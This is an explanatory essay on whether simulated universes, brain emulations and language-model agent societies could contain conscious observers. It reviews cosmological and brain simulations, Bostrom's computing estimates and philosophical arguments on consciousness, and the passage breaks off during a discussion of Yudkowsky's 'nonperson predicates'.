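# The Ethics of Simulating Universes That Contain Conscious Observers

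## What universe simulations contain today, and what observers would add

The ethics of simulating universes concerns what people may do to conscious beings inside a computation and what they would owe those beings. Cosmologists use supercomputers to model the history of the universe from shortly after the Big Bang to the present. Their models contain gas, galaxies and dark matter (the unseen material that makes up most of the mass in the universe), none of which can be harmed. If someone built a model detailed enough to contain conscious observers, ordinary decisions such as whether to rerun it with a different setting or switch it off when funding ends could affect those observers.

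A simulation is a computation that models how a system changes over time by repeatedly applying a set of rules to its current state to compute the next. A surrogate model is a trained model that predicts the outcome of a simulation without computing the steps. Cosmologists usually call this an "emulator", which can be confused with brain emulation. The makers of a simulation are the people who build it, run it and can stop it.

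A simulated observer is a being inside a simulation that perceives and reasons about its world. The term leaves open whether the being is conscious, meaning that it has subjective experiences. Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. A being has moral status if it matters for its own sake, so that others can wrong it. Philosophers call such a being a moral patient.

A whole brain emulation is software that reproduces a particular brain's functioning in enough detail to behave as that brain would. The broader term "digital mind" covers any mind that runs on a computer, whether copied from a brain, evolved or designed. People who think such minds are possible usually rely on functionalism, the view that mental states depend on how a system's parts interact and not on what the parts are made of. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls moral harm to beings inside a computation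 "mind crime". The subject's best-known thought experiment is also his: the ancestor simulation, a simulation of the makers' own past that includes the people who lived in it. His 2003 simulation argument is that either almost no civilisations run ancestor simulations or we are probably in one.

### Three ways to map cosmic history

Cosmologists can infer the history of the universe from data. Light from distant galaxies takes a long time to reach us, so telescopes show more distant galaxies as they were longer ago. The faint radiation left over from the early universe also records how lumpy matter was near the start. Scientists used the Planck satellite's measurements of that radiation to estimate the few numbers that determine how structure grows, including the shares of ordinary and dark matter. This kind of inference describes a past that has already happened, so it adds no observers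 beyond those who already existed.

A surrogate model takes a description of the early universe and predicts a description of a later one in a single pass. It can do this because its builders have trained it on many examples of output from full simulations.

A simulation computes the history step by step, and here the ethical question gets its grip. Perceiving and reasoning take time, and a simulation passes through a sequence of states in which such processes could in principle unfold. A surrogate that jumps from the beginning to the end does not compute that sequence. (A surrogate good enough to predict what particular people would say and do is a harder case, since it might have to model their thinking to get the answer right.)

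### How a cosmological simulation works

The standard example is Frontier-E, named after the Frontier supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. In *Cosmological Hydrodynamics at Exascale*, Frontiere, Emberson and colleagues (2025) describe a simulated cube 15.3 billion light-years on a side, containing four trillion particles, half representing dark matter and half ordinary matter. Wells, Buehlmann and colleagues (2026), in *OpenCosmo*, still call it the largest simulation that includes gas. The Hyper-Millennium run in *Reproducing Abell 2744 with the HyperMillennium Simulation* (2025) has slightly more particles, 4.2 trillion, but it has no gas because they all represent dark matter.

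A run like this starts with matter spread almost evenly, apart from slight ripples in its density. Researchers normally draw the ripples at random, with statistics that match the observed early universe. The result has galaxies of the right kinds in the right proportions, but no Milky Way or Earth. It differs from an ancestor simulation because it doesn't replay our universe's history.

The program then repeats a cycle. It works out the force on each particle, moves the particles a little, and works out the forces again. For gravity, the force between particles *i* and *j* has the form

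**F**ᵢⱼ = −G mᵢ mⱼ **r**ᵢⱼ / (rᵢⱼ² + εᵢ² + εⱼ²)^(3/2)

where G is the gravitational constant, the m's are the two masses, **r**ᵢⱼ is the separation between the particles and rᵢⱼ its length. The small lengths ε stop the force from shooting up when two particles pass close to each other. That is reasonable, because a particle stands for a diffuse cloud of matter and two clouds would not collide like billiard balls.

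Applying the formula to every pair of particles is impractical. Four trillion particles make about 10²⁵ pairs, and going through them once would take more arithmetic than the entire Frontier-E simulation. The code, CRK-HACC, instead computes the slowly varying pull of distant matter on a grid of two trillion cells and handles only nearby matter in detail.

Gas adds pressure, shocks and heat, which the code estimates for each gas particle from about 270 neighbours. Stars, exploding stars and black holes are far too small to simulate individually, so researchers mimic their combined effect with formulas called subgrid models. For instance, where the gas becomes dense enough, a rule turns some of it into particles that represent populations of stars. In a companion paper, *Modeling Galaxy Formation in Cosmological Simulations with CRK-HACC* (2025), Frontiere, Emberson and colleagues describe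 tuning these rules until the simulated galaxies and clusters resembled observed ones. They also list what they do not try to reproduce, including the faintest galaxies and the detailed shapes of individual ones.

All this takes a lot of computing time. Frontier-E ran for 196 hours, just over a week, on 9,000 of Frontier's nodes, while a matching run with gravity alone took under 12. Its peak speed was 513 petaflops, or 513 quadrillion arithmetic operations a second, and its sustained speed was about 420 petaflops. The machine wrote more than 100 petabytes of data during the run, mostly backups in case of a crash. The same job would have taken about a year on ordinary processors, according to the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Simulating the cosmos*.

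The mass of each particle is a better guide than the number of particles to whether a simulation could contain observers. Wells and colleagues list smaller runs with the same cosmology and particle spacing as Frontier-E, so the particle masses should also be the same. In those runs, a dark-matter particle has 1.7 × 10⁹ times the mass of the Sun. A gas particle has 3.2 × 10⁸ times the mass of the Sun, or about 10¹⁴ times the mass of the Earth. At that resolution, a galaxy as heavy as the Milky Way consists of about 600 pairs of particles.

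The time steps are also too long to represent living things. Frontier-E covers cosmic history in 625 main steps, averaging about 22 million years each. The code divides these into as many as thousands of smaller steps where simulating the gas requires it, but a typical small step still spans thousands of years. So nothing in Frontier-E corresponds to a planet or an animal, and its contents raise no moral question.

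### What AI has changed

In 2019 a group around the astrophysicist Shirley Ho published the Deep Density Displacement Model, or D3M, a surrogate model that the press called the first AI simulation of the universe. In *Learning to Predict the Cosmological Structure Formation*, He, Li and colleagues (2018) generated 10,000 pairs of examples. Each pair consisted of a crude estimate, in which every particle moves in a straight line, and a simplified gravity simulation from the same start. They trained a neural network to turn the first into the second. On 1,000 test cases, its predictions of how far particles had moved were off by 2.8% on average, compared with 9.3% for the quick method that cosmologists had commonly used. The network also worked on universes whose basic parameters differed from those in its training examples, which surprised the researchers.

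Ho said in the Simons Foundation's *The First AI Simulation of the Universe Is Fast and Accurate* (2019) that D3M took "a few milliseconds" per run, compared with a couple of minutes for other fast methods. A Weird Things blog post, *how an artificial intelligence learned to understand the universe* (2019), gives the more exact figure of 30 milliseconds. The simulated universes were small, each with 32,768 particles in a cube 600 million light-years wide. Neighbouring particles started nearly 19 million light-years apart. D3M could not have been built without the earlier simulations that supplied its training examples.

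A more recent project puts a surrogate inside a simulation. In *The First Star-by-star N-body/Hydrodynamics Simulation of Our Galaxy*, Hirashima, Harada and colleagues (2025) set out to model the Milky Way down to single stars, in work led from the Japanese research institute RIKEN. Supernovae were the obstacle because when a massive star explodes, the gas around it becomes so hot and fast that the program must advance in steps of a century or two, which slows the computation for the other hundred billion stars.

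When the team's program finds a star that will explode in the next step, it copies the gas in a cube about 200 light-years wide around that star and sends it to a separate group of processors. There a neural network, trained on detailed simulations of explosions, predicts how the gas will be distributed 100,000 years later. The main program continues in steps of 2,000 years as if nothing had exploded, and after 50 steps it swaps in the predicted gas. The program therefore simulates most of the galaxy step by step but uses a prediction to skip 100,000 years for the gas near each explosion.

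Hirashima and colleagues took 2.78 hours to simulate a million years, using 300 billion particles on nearly all of Japan's Fugaku supercomputer. They estimate that a conventional code would need 315 hours, 113 times as long. They got that estimate by scaling up another group's timings from a run 2,000 times smaller, so it deserves some caution. Their code seems to be about ten times faster than the same code without the neural network, which had to take time steps ten times shorter, though they expect the gain to grow later in a run.

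The finished simulation also covered less time than the headlines implied. RIKEN's *The simulated Milky Way* (2025) reports that it covered 10,000 years, in five steps of 2,000 years. Simulating a billion years, enough to follow the galaxy through a few rotations, would take about four months at the measured speed. Each gas or star particle has three-quarters of the mass of the Sun, which is hundreds of millions of times less than a gas particle in Frontier-E but still 250,000 times the mass of the Earth. AI has made cosmological simulations faster and more detailed, but their resolution is still nowhere near the scale of an observer.

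### Simulated nervous systems and simulated societies

Two other families of simulation come much closer to minds, and neither has anything to do with cosmology.

Neuroscientists have simulated the whole brain of a fruit fly. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues published the model in 2024, with more than 125,000 neurons and about 50 million connections. They took the wiring from an electron-microscope map of a real fly's brain. Every neuron in the model adds up its incoming signals and fires when the total passes a threshold. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the neurons that drive feeding, and experiments on living flies confirmed many of the model's predictions. Because it starts from one animal's actual connections, the model is the nearest thing to a whole brain emulation for any animal that walks and flies, although it leaves out much of what real neurons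 do.

To simulate larger brains, researchers have to trade size against detail. In 2025 a group used the Fugaku supercomputer to simulate the entire cortex of a mouse in biophysical detail, with 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses (the junctions through which one neuron affects another). In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) gave up some of that detail to simulate a larger network. They used China's LineShine supercomputer to run 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, the usual estimates for a human brain.

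CerebroSim is far from a simulated person, despite its size. Its neurons follow a simple threshold rule, much like those in the fly model. Brain scans supplied the amount of grey matter in each small block of tissue and the likely strength of the links between blocks, but within those limits the program wires the neurons at random. The synapses never change, so the network cannot learn. It has no body or senses and receives only random background input. The researchers want to use such networks to study epilepsy and other disorders. From the run, they show only the firing of 5,638 neurons in the region that handles touch, under normal and epileptic conditions.

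Computer scientists also simulate societies. They build each simulated person, or agent, from a language model, a program trained to continue text. They give the model a character to play, a record of what has happened to that character and a set of actions to choose from. In *Generative Agents* (2023), Park and colleagues put 25 agents in a small virtual town. They gave one agent the intention of holding a Valentine's Day party, and the agents then spread the invitation, arranged to go together and arrived on time. In a later study, Park and others interviewed 1,052 real people and built an agent from each interview. On a standard social survey, the agents reproduced those people's answers 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

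These agents perceive their town in a limited sense, and they reason about it in words. Judged only by their behaviour, they come closer to the definition of a simulated observer than anything in Frontier-E or CerebroSim, whether or not any of them is conscious. The town has very little physics. It is a list of places and objects with short descriptions, such as a stove that is on or off.

### The cost of adding minds

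Bostrom's 2003 paper, *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?*, gives the standard estimate of the computing needed to simulate the minds of everyone who has ever lived. He assumes 10¹¹ people, 50 years of life each, 30 million seconds in a year, and between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations a second for one brain. The lower figure comes from scaling up the computing needed to reproduce what a small patch of the retina does. The higher one comes from the number of synapses and how often they fire. The table shows the calculation from his inputs and compares the result with a week at Frontier-E's peak speed, about 3 × 10²³ operations.

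| | If a brain needs 10¹⁴ operations a second | If a brain needs 10¹⁷ operations a second |
|---|---|---|
| Operations for one 50-year life | 1.5 × 10²³ | 1.5 × 10²⁶ |
| Operations for 10¹¹ such lives | 1.5 × 10³⁴ | 1.5 × 10³⁷ |
| Total printed in Bostrom's paper | 10³³ | 10³⁶ |
| Lives in one week at Frontier-E's peak | about 2 | about 1/500 |
| Time for all 10¹¹ lives at that peak | about 900 million years | about 900 billion years |

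The printed totals are too low by a factor of 15, but the error doesn't affect Bostrom's argument. He compares the total with the capacity of a planet-sized computer, which he estimates could perform 10⁴² operations a second. He concludes that it could compute the whole mental history of humankind with less than a millionth of the operations it performs in one second. Correct multiplication raises the upper estimate to 15 millionths.

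The uncertainty about the brain matters far more for present-day machines. On the lowest estimate of the computation a brain requires, an existing computer could simulate two whole human lives in a week. On the highest, it could simulate a little over five weeks of one life. These figures slightly overstate the machine's capacity, because 513 petaflops is the speed of the code's fastest routine. But the actual run lasted 196 hours, longer than a week, and that time at the sustained speed gives almost the same total. So it is not obvious that a lack of computing power is what prevents today's makers from simulating a single mind, though simulating the population of a planet is far out of reach.

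The estimate leaves out at least three things, including memory. Simulating neurons mostly means fetching the right synapses at the right moment. CerebroSim ran at 24.44 petaflops, about 1% of the rated speed of the nodes it used, whereas Frontier-E sustained roughly a quarter of the rated speed of its nodes. An operation count taken from a cosmological run will therefore understate the computing power needed to simulate a brain. Memory capacity is a smaller problem, since 100 trillion synapses at ten bytes each would fill one petabyte, and LineShine has about ten. In one test, Feng and colleagues also cut memory use to 21.8% of the baseline by storing no synapses and regenerating them from a random seed whenever a neuron fired. The method works because the simulated wiring was random. A real person's synapses carry what that person has learned, so an emulation would have to store them.

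The estimate also covers only brains, not their surroundings. Bostrom argues that the makers could simulate the surroundings only as finely as the inhabitants would notice, adding microscopic detail when someone looks through a microscope. That is plausible, though nobody knows how much computation it would take to keep such a world consistent for billions of careful observers, including physicists. Computing everything from the bottom up is not a realistic alternative. A human body has about 7 × 10²⁷ atoms, and one operation for each would take more than 20,000 weeks at Frontier-E's peak speed, with the body still in its first instant. The first universe simulation with observers would therefore probably combine minds that someone had built or copied with a roughly rendered world, rather than scale up Frontier-E until life evolved out of simulated gas. In that case, the makers would have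 put the observers there on purpose.

Bostrom also assumes in his figures that someone knows what to compute. Researchers have a wiring diagram for the fly but still don't know much of what each neuron does with its signals. They have no wiring diagram of the human brain at the level of single synapses. Feng and colleagues note that no existing technique captures individual neurons' firing, their connections and whole-brain activity at the same time. They left learning out of CerebroSim because there was too little biological evidence to set the parameters, and they acknowledge an apparent mismatch between what networks of this type produce and what brain scanners record.

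## Whether a simulated observer could be conscious

Suppose neuroscientists filled those gaps and a computer could run a complete model of one woman's brain, including learning, connected to a simulated body in a simulated world. The simulated woman would talk about her headaches and her plans just as the original would. Whether she would feel anything is a separate question. The usual argument that she would has two premises:

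1. A detailed enough simulation of a brain has the same functional organisation as the brain.
2. Systems with the same functional organisation have the same experiences.

If both premises are true, a simulation of a conscious person's brain is conscious too. Philosophers have mostly debated the second premise, but the first is at least as doubtful for a simulated universe.

The philosopher David Chalmers gives the best-known defence of the second premise, which he calls the principle of organizational invariance, in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). To describe a system's functional organisation, one lists its components, the states each can be in, and the rules by which each component's next state depends on the current states of the others and on input from outside. The list doesn't include materials. A physical system has that organisation if one can divide it into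 parts whose states cause each other to change as the rules describe.

A system's organisation can be described at many levels of detail. At a very coarse level, a brain is two hemispheres that affect each other. Chalmers requires a level fine enough to determine how the system would behave in any circumstances, and he thinks the level of single neurons is probably fine enough for a brain. CerebroSim doesn't meet that standard for any real person, because its wiring is random and doesn't reproduce anyone's behaviour.

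The principle is a claim about the laws of nature. Chalmers accepts that we can imagine a being organised exactly like us that feels nothing. He argues only that no such being could exist under the laws we have. Someone who believes that consciousness is something beyond physical processes can therefore accept the principle, and many objections to it come from people who think consciousness is entirely physical.

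### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Chalmers supports the principle with two thought experiments. In the first, he assumes that the principle is false, so that a silicon copy of his brain, called Robot, could have the same organisation as his brain but feel nothing. He then imagines changing into Robot in small steps.

A surgeon replaces one of a person's neurons with a chip that responds to every incoming signal exactly as the neuron did. Converters translate between the chip's digital signals and the chemistry around it. Next the surgeon replaces a neighbouring neuron and connects the two chips directly, so that converters remain only at the edge of the silicon region. The surgeon continues until every neuron has been replaced. Since each chip does its neuron's job, the brain's organisation and the person's behaviour stay the same throughout.

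If Robot feels nothing, experience must have disappeared somewhere along the way. If it vanished all at once, a single neuron would make the difference between a rich mental life and none. If that neuron were itself replaced in smaller steps, a few molecules would make the difference. Chalmers points out that no known fundamental law has sudden jumps like that.

The alternative is that experience faded. Chalmers imagines Joe, who is halfway between himself and Robot. At a basketball game, Joe exclaims about the players' bright red and yellow uniforms, but he actually experiences something like pale pink. He says he has a throbbing headache but feels only a slight twinge. Joe is conscious and thinks clearly, yet he is wrong about almost everything he is experiencing. Chalmers finds it much easier to believe that nothing faded and that Robot is conscious.

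The philosopher John Searle had imagined a similar patient who realises he is going blind, tries to cry out, and hears his own voice calmly reporting a red object. Chalmers replies that this horrified thought would have to occur somewhere in the brain. But every remaining neuron is doing exactly what it would have done if the patient were enjoying the game, and Searle doesn't think the chips are having the thought.

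A better objection is that real people are sometimes badly wrong about their experiences. Some patients who have gone blind insist that they can see. Chalmers answers that those patients have a damaged ability to form beliefs, whereas Joe reasons as well as anyone.

The second thought experiment covers the possibility that a silicon brain would have different experiences from ours, such as seeing blue where we see red. The brain is replaced a tenth at a time. Red and blue are too different for ten unnoticeable changes to connect them, so two consecutive stages must differ noticeably in experience, though only a tenth of the brain differs physically between them. A surgeon builds the silicon version of that tenth, installs it next to the original circuit as a backup, and adds a switch between the two.

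When someone flips the switch, the patient's experience of the apple changes from red to blue, and when they flip it back, it changes to red again. The patient, looking straight at the apple, never notices, because the flow of signals through the rest of the brain hasn't changed. Chalmers finds this even harder to believe than Joe's case. If it could happen, he adds, it might be happening to all of us now, since the molecules in our neurons change constantly while the neurons go on doing the same jobs.

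He limits the switch to a small part of the brain because one could say that swapping half the brain would create a new person, who would have no earlier experience to compare with the present one.

He also admits some loopholes, two of which matter for simulations. First, a simulated brain might run much more slowly than a living one, and nobody could splice a slow circuit into a fast brain. Chalmers would instead perform the test on a slowed-down version of the brain, which leaves open only the odd possibility that a change of speed alone alters experience. Second, a simulated observer might start with memories of a childhood that never happened. The switch can't change a person's past, but gradual replacement can, so history could at most affect what the observer feels, not whether she feels anything.

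Both thought experiments rely on people's ability to notice their own experiences. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, argues that introspection could easily miss the change. If the switched circuit sends exactly the same signals to the front of the brain as before, the introspective processes there receive no new information. Anyone who distrusts Robot's reports about its feelings might also question Joe's, since chips help produce them.

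Performing the experiment wouldn't settle the matter, because the patient would report no change even if there was one. Chalmers describes his case as a plausibility argument, and I think it makes the second premise more likely without proving it.

### From chips to software

In these thought experiments, each physical chip takes the place of a neuron and affects its neighbours by sending them a current. An ordinary computer simulating a brain instead stores each neuron as a few numbers in memory. A processor fetches the numbers for one neuron, adds up the signals arriving from others, writes back the new values and moves on to the next neuron. The numbers never act on each other directly, so someone could accept every step from the brain to Robot and still deny that this machine has the brain's organisation.

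Chalmers briefly considers a similar case, in which a tiny person replaces each neuron and does its job. The people then start to take over one another's neurons, keeping written notes on the state of each, until a single clerk does all the work from an enormous pile of notes. The clerk and the notes are more or less a processor and its memory. Chalmers argues that the same reasoning applies at each step, so the whole system would have experiences, although the clerk would not share them. He adds the condition that the marks on paper must preserve the brain's causal organisation, and a critic can deny that they do.

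One way to test the condition is to interfere with the system and see what happens. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, use a toy system with two variables, x and y, and an input u, each of which is either 0 or 1. At every step,

xₜ₊₁ = yₜ  and  yₜ₊₁ = xₜ ⊕ uₜ

where ⊕ gives 1 if the two values differ and 0 if they are the same. If x starts at 1, y starts at 0 and u stays at 0, then x runs 1, 0, 1, 0. If someone sets y to 1 at the start, x runs 1, 1, 1, 1. A computer that keeps x and y in two memory cells and follows the same rules will respond in the same way when someone changes the matching cell. A recording of the first run would carry on playing 1, 0, 1, 0.

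Kanai and Ma also require that the states be real divisions in the machine that affect what it does next, not groupings that an observer has invented. Without this requirement, they would face the philosopher Hilary Putnam's old objection that, with a contrived enough code, one can interpret the successive states of a rock as the steps of any computation, including a mind. The rock fails the interference test because poking it doesn't produce the changes that the code predicts.

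The memory cells in a brain simulation seem to do much better on this test than the rock. Changing the number stored in one alters what the simulated neurons do next, whatever anyone thinks the number stands for. Still, Kanai and Ma say that whether an ordinary computer passes depends on how both its hardware and its software are organised.

The argument that a simulated observer could be conscious needs one more step if the universe is simulated at the level of physics. Such a program stores the properties of particles, and a neuron exists only as a pattern in that data. The pattern may be scattered across the computer's memory, and the particles that make it up may change from one moment to the next.

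Real neurons are patterns too, made of atoms that come and go. We can treat them as components because what they do next depends mostly on what the neurons around them are doing, and not on the position of every atom. Kanai and Ma give a formal version of this condition. Leaving out inputs and interference, let F be the rule that moves the detailed state x forward by one step, and let P be the summary that turns a detailed state into a description of the neurons. The neurons form a level of organisation in their own right if there is a rule G such that

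P(F(x)) = G(P(x))

for every detailed state x. In other words, moving the particles forward and then summarising gives the same answer as summarising first and then moving the neurons forward.

If this is roughly true of real brains, and the program simulates physics accurately at whatever scale neurons depend on, it should be roughly true of simulated brains too. The simulation would then contain neurons even if its makers had never labelled them, so the step from neurons to physics seems safer than the step from chips to software. That step is unnecessary if the makers put ready-made minds into a roughly rendered world, because they would store the neurons explicitly.

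### A simulated storm wets nothing

*Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (Elamrani, 2025) explains Searle's distinction between weak AI, which uses computers as a tool for studying minds, and strong AI, the view that a computer with the right program literally has a mind. Searle argued against strong AI with his Chinese room thought experiment. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows instructions for arranging Chinese characters. The answers make sense to Chinese speakers outside, but the person doesn't understand them. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. He also saw no more reason to expect a simulated brain to have a mind than to expect a simulated storm to make anyone wet.

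The usual reply to the storm example is that a simulated calculation is still a calculation. If a program simulates a pocket calculator adding 17 and 25, its answer of 42 is as correct as a real calculator's. Some properties survive simulation and others don't, so the storm example doesn't show which kind consciousness is. People will compare consciousness to addition if they think it is a matter of organisation, and to rain if they think it is a matter of chemistry.

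The storm is also a weaker example when the computer simulates the whole world. The simulated rain won't wet the machine room, but it can soak the simulated people's coats and make them run for shelter. Kanai and Ma make a similar point about simulated water, in which a virtual body can float or sink. If an observer's experiences depend on how her brain responds to the rain, it doesn't matter that the programmers stay dry. Searle could answer that simulated rain still isn't rain and that consciousness comes from what brain tissue physically does. That view is consistent, but he would need to explain which physical property matters.

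Kanai and Ma's main theorem is that if consciousness depends only on a system's own causal organisation, then any system with a brain's organisation has the same consciousness. They admit that this follows almost immediately from their definitions, so it can't persuade anyone who rejects that premise. But it does show that calling something a simulation doesn't settle whether it is conscious. They therefore ask every critic to name what the simulation lacks, which two theories do.

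### The same program on a different machine

Integrated information theory, proposed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, holds that consciousness depends on how much the physical parts of a system affect each other as a whole, beyond what they would do separately. A quantity called Φ (phi) measures this. A network whose signals only travel forward has a Φ of zero.

Two systems can therefore do the same thing and differ in consciousness. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives an example from the theory's literature, in which three small networks compute the same function and pass through the same overall states but have different values of Φ. One of them divides into two smaller entities, each with very little Φ.

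Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, applied the theory to simulation. They compared pairs of systems built from simple on/off units. In each pair, a basic computer with a stored program perfectly simulated the other system. The computer matched the other system's function but not its experience, as the theory defines it, and this held whatever the simulated system was doing. They concluded that a digital computer could simulate our behaviour, and possibly even the neurons in our brains, without having our experiences.

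According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), a computer's circuits would probably not count as one entity on this theory. They would break down into many parts with no meaningful causal structure, whatever software the computer was running. A perfect brain simulation on conventional hardware would then have almost no consciousness. But according to the same paper, a silicon brain could be conscious as we are if its causal structure closely resembled that of a natural brain. A robot with a chip for every neuron and a wire for every connection might qualify.

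Two laboratories could therefore run the same program, with the same simulated woman saying the same things, and only one of them might create a conscious being. Reading the code wouldn't reveal which. A universe simulated from physics upwards would be especially unlikely to contain conscious observers, because nobody could wire a machine in advance to match brains that had yet to evolve inside it.

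Critics object to how far the theory separates consciousness from behaviour. A network without loops can reproduce any pattern of inputs and outputs that a network with loops can produce over a given period, so the theory allows for a system that describes experiences exactly as we do but has none. Researchers learn about consciousness largely from what people say and do, and no test of that kind could show that the theory was right to treat the two networks differently. Philosophers call this the unfolding argument. Defenders accept the separation, and *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) presents it as something the theory's simple examples demonstrate.

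*Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) also uses versions of the gradual replacement argument against the theory's rejection of functionalism. One version merges Robot's chips into shared processors a few at a time, like Chalmers's clerks doubling up. The theory implies that Robot's consciousness must shrink or break up along the way, even though its behaviour never changes. A defender of the theory has to accept either a case like Joe's or a sudden disappearance of consciousness.

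Kanai and Ma instead question two of the theory's assumptions. The first is that the units to analyse are the computer's hardware elements, when some combination of them might capture the system's organisation better. The second is that a system can be conscious only at the level of description with the most integration. Without the second assumption, a simulated brain could have experiences at its own level regardless of what the transistors were doing. Kanai and Ma don't claim to have refuted this assumption, but they argue that the verdict on simulations depends on it, so makers of simulations have a fairly specific question to follow.

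### Whether consciousness needs life

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth defends the view that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms, so a simulation may lack consciousness because it isn't alive. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI* states the view more strongly, as the claim that consciousness requires an organic, living substrate. Besides passing signals, neurons use energy, maintain their membranes and keep themselves alive, and these activities affect how they fire. A chip that copied only the signals would leave out those activities.

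This casts doubt on even the first replacement. To respond exactly as a neuron would in every circumstance, a chip might have to do more of what a living cell does than any chip could. Chalmers answers that if silicon can't do a neuron's job, then no silicon system has the brain's organisation, so this wouldn't count against his principle. Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, likewise notes that the principle is compatible with a world in which only neurons and similar materials can support the organisation that consciousness needs. Chalmers's answer therefore doesn't help makers much, because one could accept everything he says about organisation and still expect every computer simulation to be unconscious.

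Kanai and Ma respond to Seth by asking what the living material contributes. If another medium could play the same causal role, being biologically alive isn't essential, but if nothing else could, the simulation fails to produce consciousness. That is a fair question, but functionalism has a similar gap, since functionalists can't yet say how fine-grained the organisation has to be.

Biological naturalism also has different implications for different simulations. A brain emulation with no body leaves out metabolism. A universe simulated at the level of physics would include it, because the observers would eat, repair their cells and die if they stopped. A detailed universe might therefore contain the right kind of process, where a bare brain emulation would not, if consciousness depends on the way an organism keeps itself going. If it depends on actual chemistry, neither simulation would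 qualify, because even the simulated universe uses only energy from the computer's power supply.

### Trurl's kingdom in a box

Stanisław Lem's story "The Seventh Sally", from *The Cyberiad* (1965), is a good test of these views. The inventor Trurl meets a deposed tyrant stranded on a small planetoid and builds him a miniature kingdom in a box, with subjects he can rule as cruelly as he likes. Trurl is pleased with himself until he tells his friend Klapaucius, who is horrified.

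Trurl protests that it is only a model, and that the subjects' pain is just a movement of electrons he arranged himself. Klapaucius replies that the subjects' size and origin make no difference. He argues that nobody can show their suffering directly to anyone else, so we recognise sufferers by how they behave. When the two friends return to free the subjects, they find that the subjects have already escaped, founded a civilisation and got rid of their king.

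Trurl's defence fails under Chalmers's principle, because it doesn't matter who arranged the electrons or how small they are, as long as the organisation is right. But Klapaucius's standard is too low. Puppets with a clever enough script might also scream convincingly, so a functionalist would want to know what inside each subject produced the scream.

Under integrated information theory, the subjects could be conscious for a reason that neither character considers. They can climb out of the box, so each must be a separate physical mechanism and could have a highly integrated brain. If Trurl had instead run the kingdom as a program on a conventional computer and shown it on a screen, the king would have seen the same cruelties, but the theory implies that there would have been almost no consciousness behind them. On Seth's view, the important question is whether the subjects are alive in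 the relevant sense. They spread across the planetoid and sustain themselves there, which counts in their favour, but they are not made of living tissue.

Lem's case is easier to judge than a simulated universe because his people escape. Once they have walked out of the box and built towns, it is hard to keep calling them a model. Simulated observers could never escape in this way, however rich their lives were, so their makers would find it much easier to keep giving Trurl's answer.

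### Where opinion stands

Researchers who have thought about digital minds mostly think a simulated brain could be conscious. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including 18 digital minds researchers, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. The median respondent gave a 90% probability that conscious digital minds are possible in principle and a 73% probability that someone will eventually create one.

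They also asked about particular kinds of system:

| Type of system | Median probability that some could be conscious in principle | Median probability of being the first digital mind |
|---|---|---|
| Brain simulations | 88% | 15% |
| Machine learning systems | 70% | 50% |
| Others, such as brain-inspired or quantum hardware | 85% | 10% |
| No digital mind is ever created | – | 20% |

Respondents thought that brain simulations were the most likely to be capable of consciousness, but they expected machine learning systems to become capable of it first because companies are investing heavily in them. Many cited functional organisation, and some mentioned the thought experiment of gradually replacing neurons with artificial parts. Most sceptics doubted that functional organisation was enough for consciousness.

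These numbers probably overstate the confidence of experts in general. Caviola and Saad recruited through digital minds groups and related networks, and they warn that people who take the subject seriously were probably overrepresented. The median probability of a digital mind by 2040 was 50.5% among digital minds researchers, 35% among the philosophers and other academics, and 15% among the forecasters, of whom there were only seven. In a 2020 survey that Caviola and Saad cite, functionalism was the most popular view of consciousness among philosophers of mind, but only 36% accepted or leaned towards it.

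*From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for showing exactly where people disagree about consciousness, whereas a survey shows only how confident they are. The team includes Seth and several Google DeepMind researchers, and not all of its members share all the views in the paper. They distinguish five levels at which one can describe a system: its behaviour, its computations, its internal causal structure, its organisation as an organism, and its relationship with its environment. Theories of consciousness differ over which level is critical. Functionalists who equate consciousness with computation choose the level of computations, and integrated information theory belongs at the level of internal causal structure. Claims that consciousness requires certain materials act as extra conditions on the levels.

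To use the method, one first assigns each level a probability of being the critical one. One then estimates, from a list of indicators, how likely the system is to have what consciousness requires at that level. The overall estimate is a weighted average,

C = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + w₄p₄ + w₅p₅

where each w is the probability that a level is critical and each p is the estimate for the system at that level. Chandaria and colleagues checked that the model gave sensible results for a human and a thermostat. For current language models, the answer ranged from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending on the assumptions. They stress that this range shows how much the assumptions matter and is not a measurement of how likely the models are to be conscious.

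As a simplified example, suppose that a brain is simulated perfectly on a conventional computer, whose physical structure is nothing like a brain's. One might then set p₁ and p₂ to 1 and the rest to 0, so that C is w₁ + w₂. Someone who gives the first two levels a combined weight of 60% would estimate a 60% chance that the simulated woman is conscious, while someone who gives them 10% would estimate 10%. These two people could agree on every detail of the program and the computer, and learning more about either would not bring their estimates closer together.

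## When a model of a person becomes a person

People could also create a simulated observer without meaning to. The simulated woman in the last section existed because someone decided to copy a brain. Suppose instead that an AI has to reconstruct a country's history from incomplete records. Simulating gravity and gas won't explain why a city emptied one summer or why a general turned his army back, so the AI has to predict what people did. As its predictions improve, its calculations may come to resemble those people's thinking.

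In *Nonperson Predicates*, a blog post from December 2008, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that a very accurate model of a person might have to follow a simplified version of the person's thoughts. He drew a comparison with the history of astronomy. Early astronomers predicted the planets' positions with cycles and epicycles, which looked little like the real solar system. Later astronomers made far better predictions by calculating, moment by moment, where a simplified version of each planet would be. Their method was so accurate that Uranus's departures from its calculated orbit revealed Neptune.

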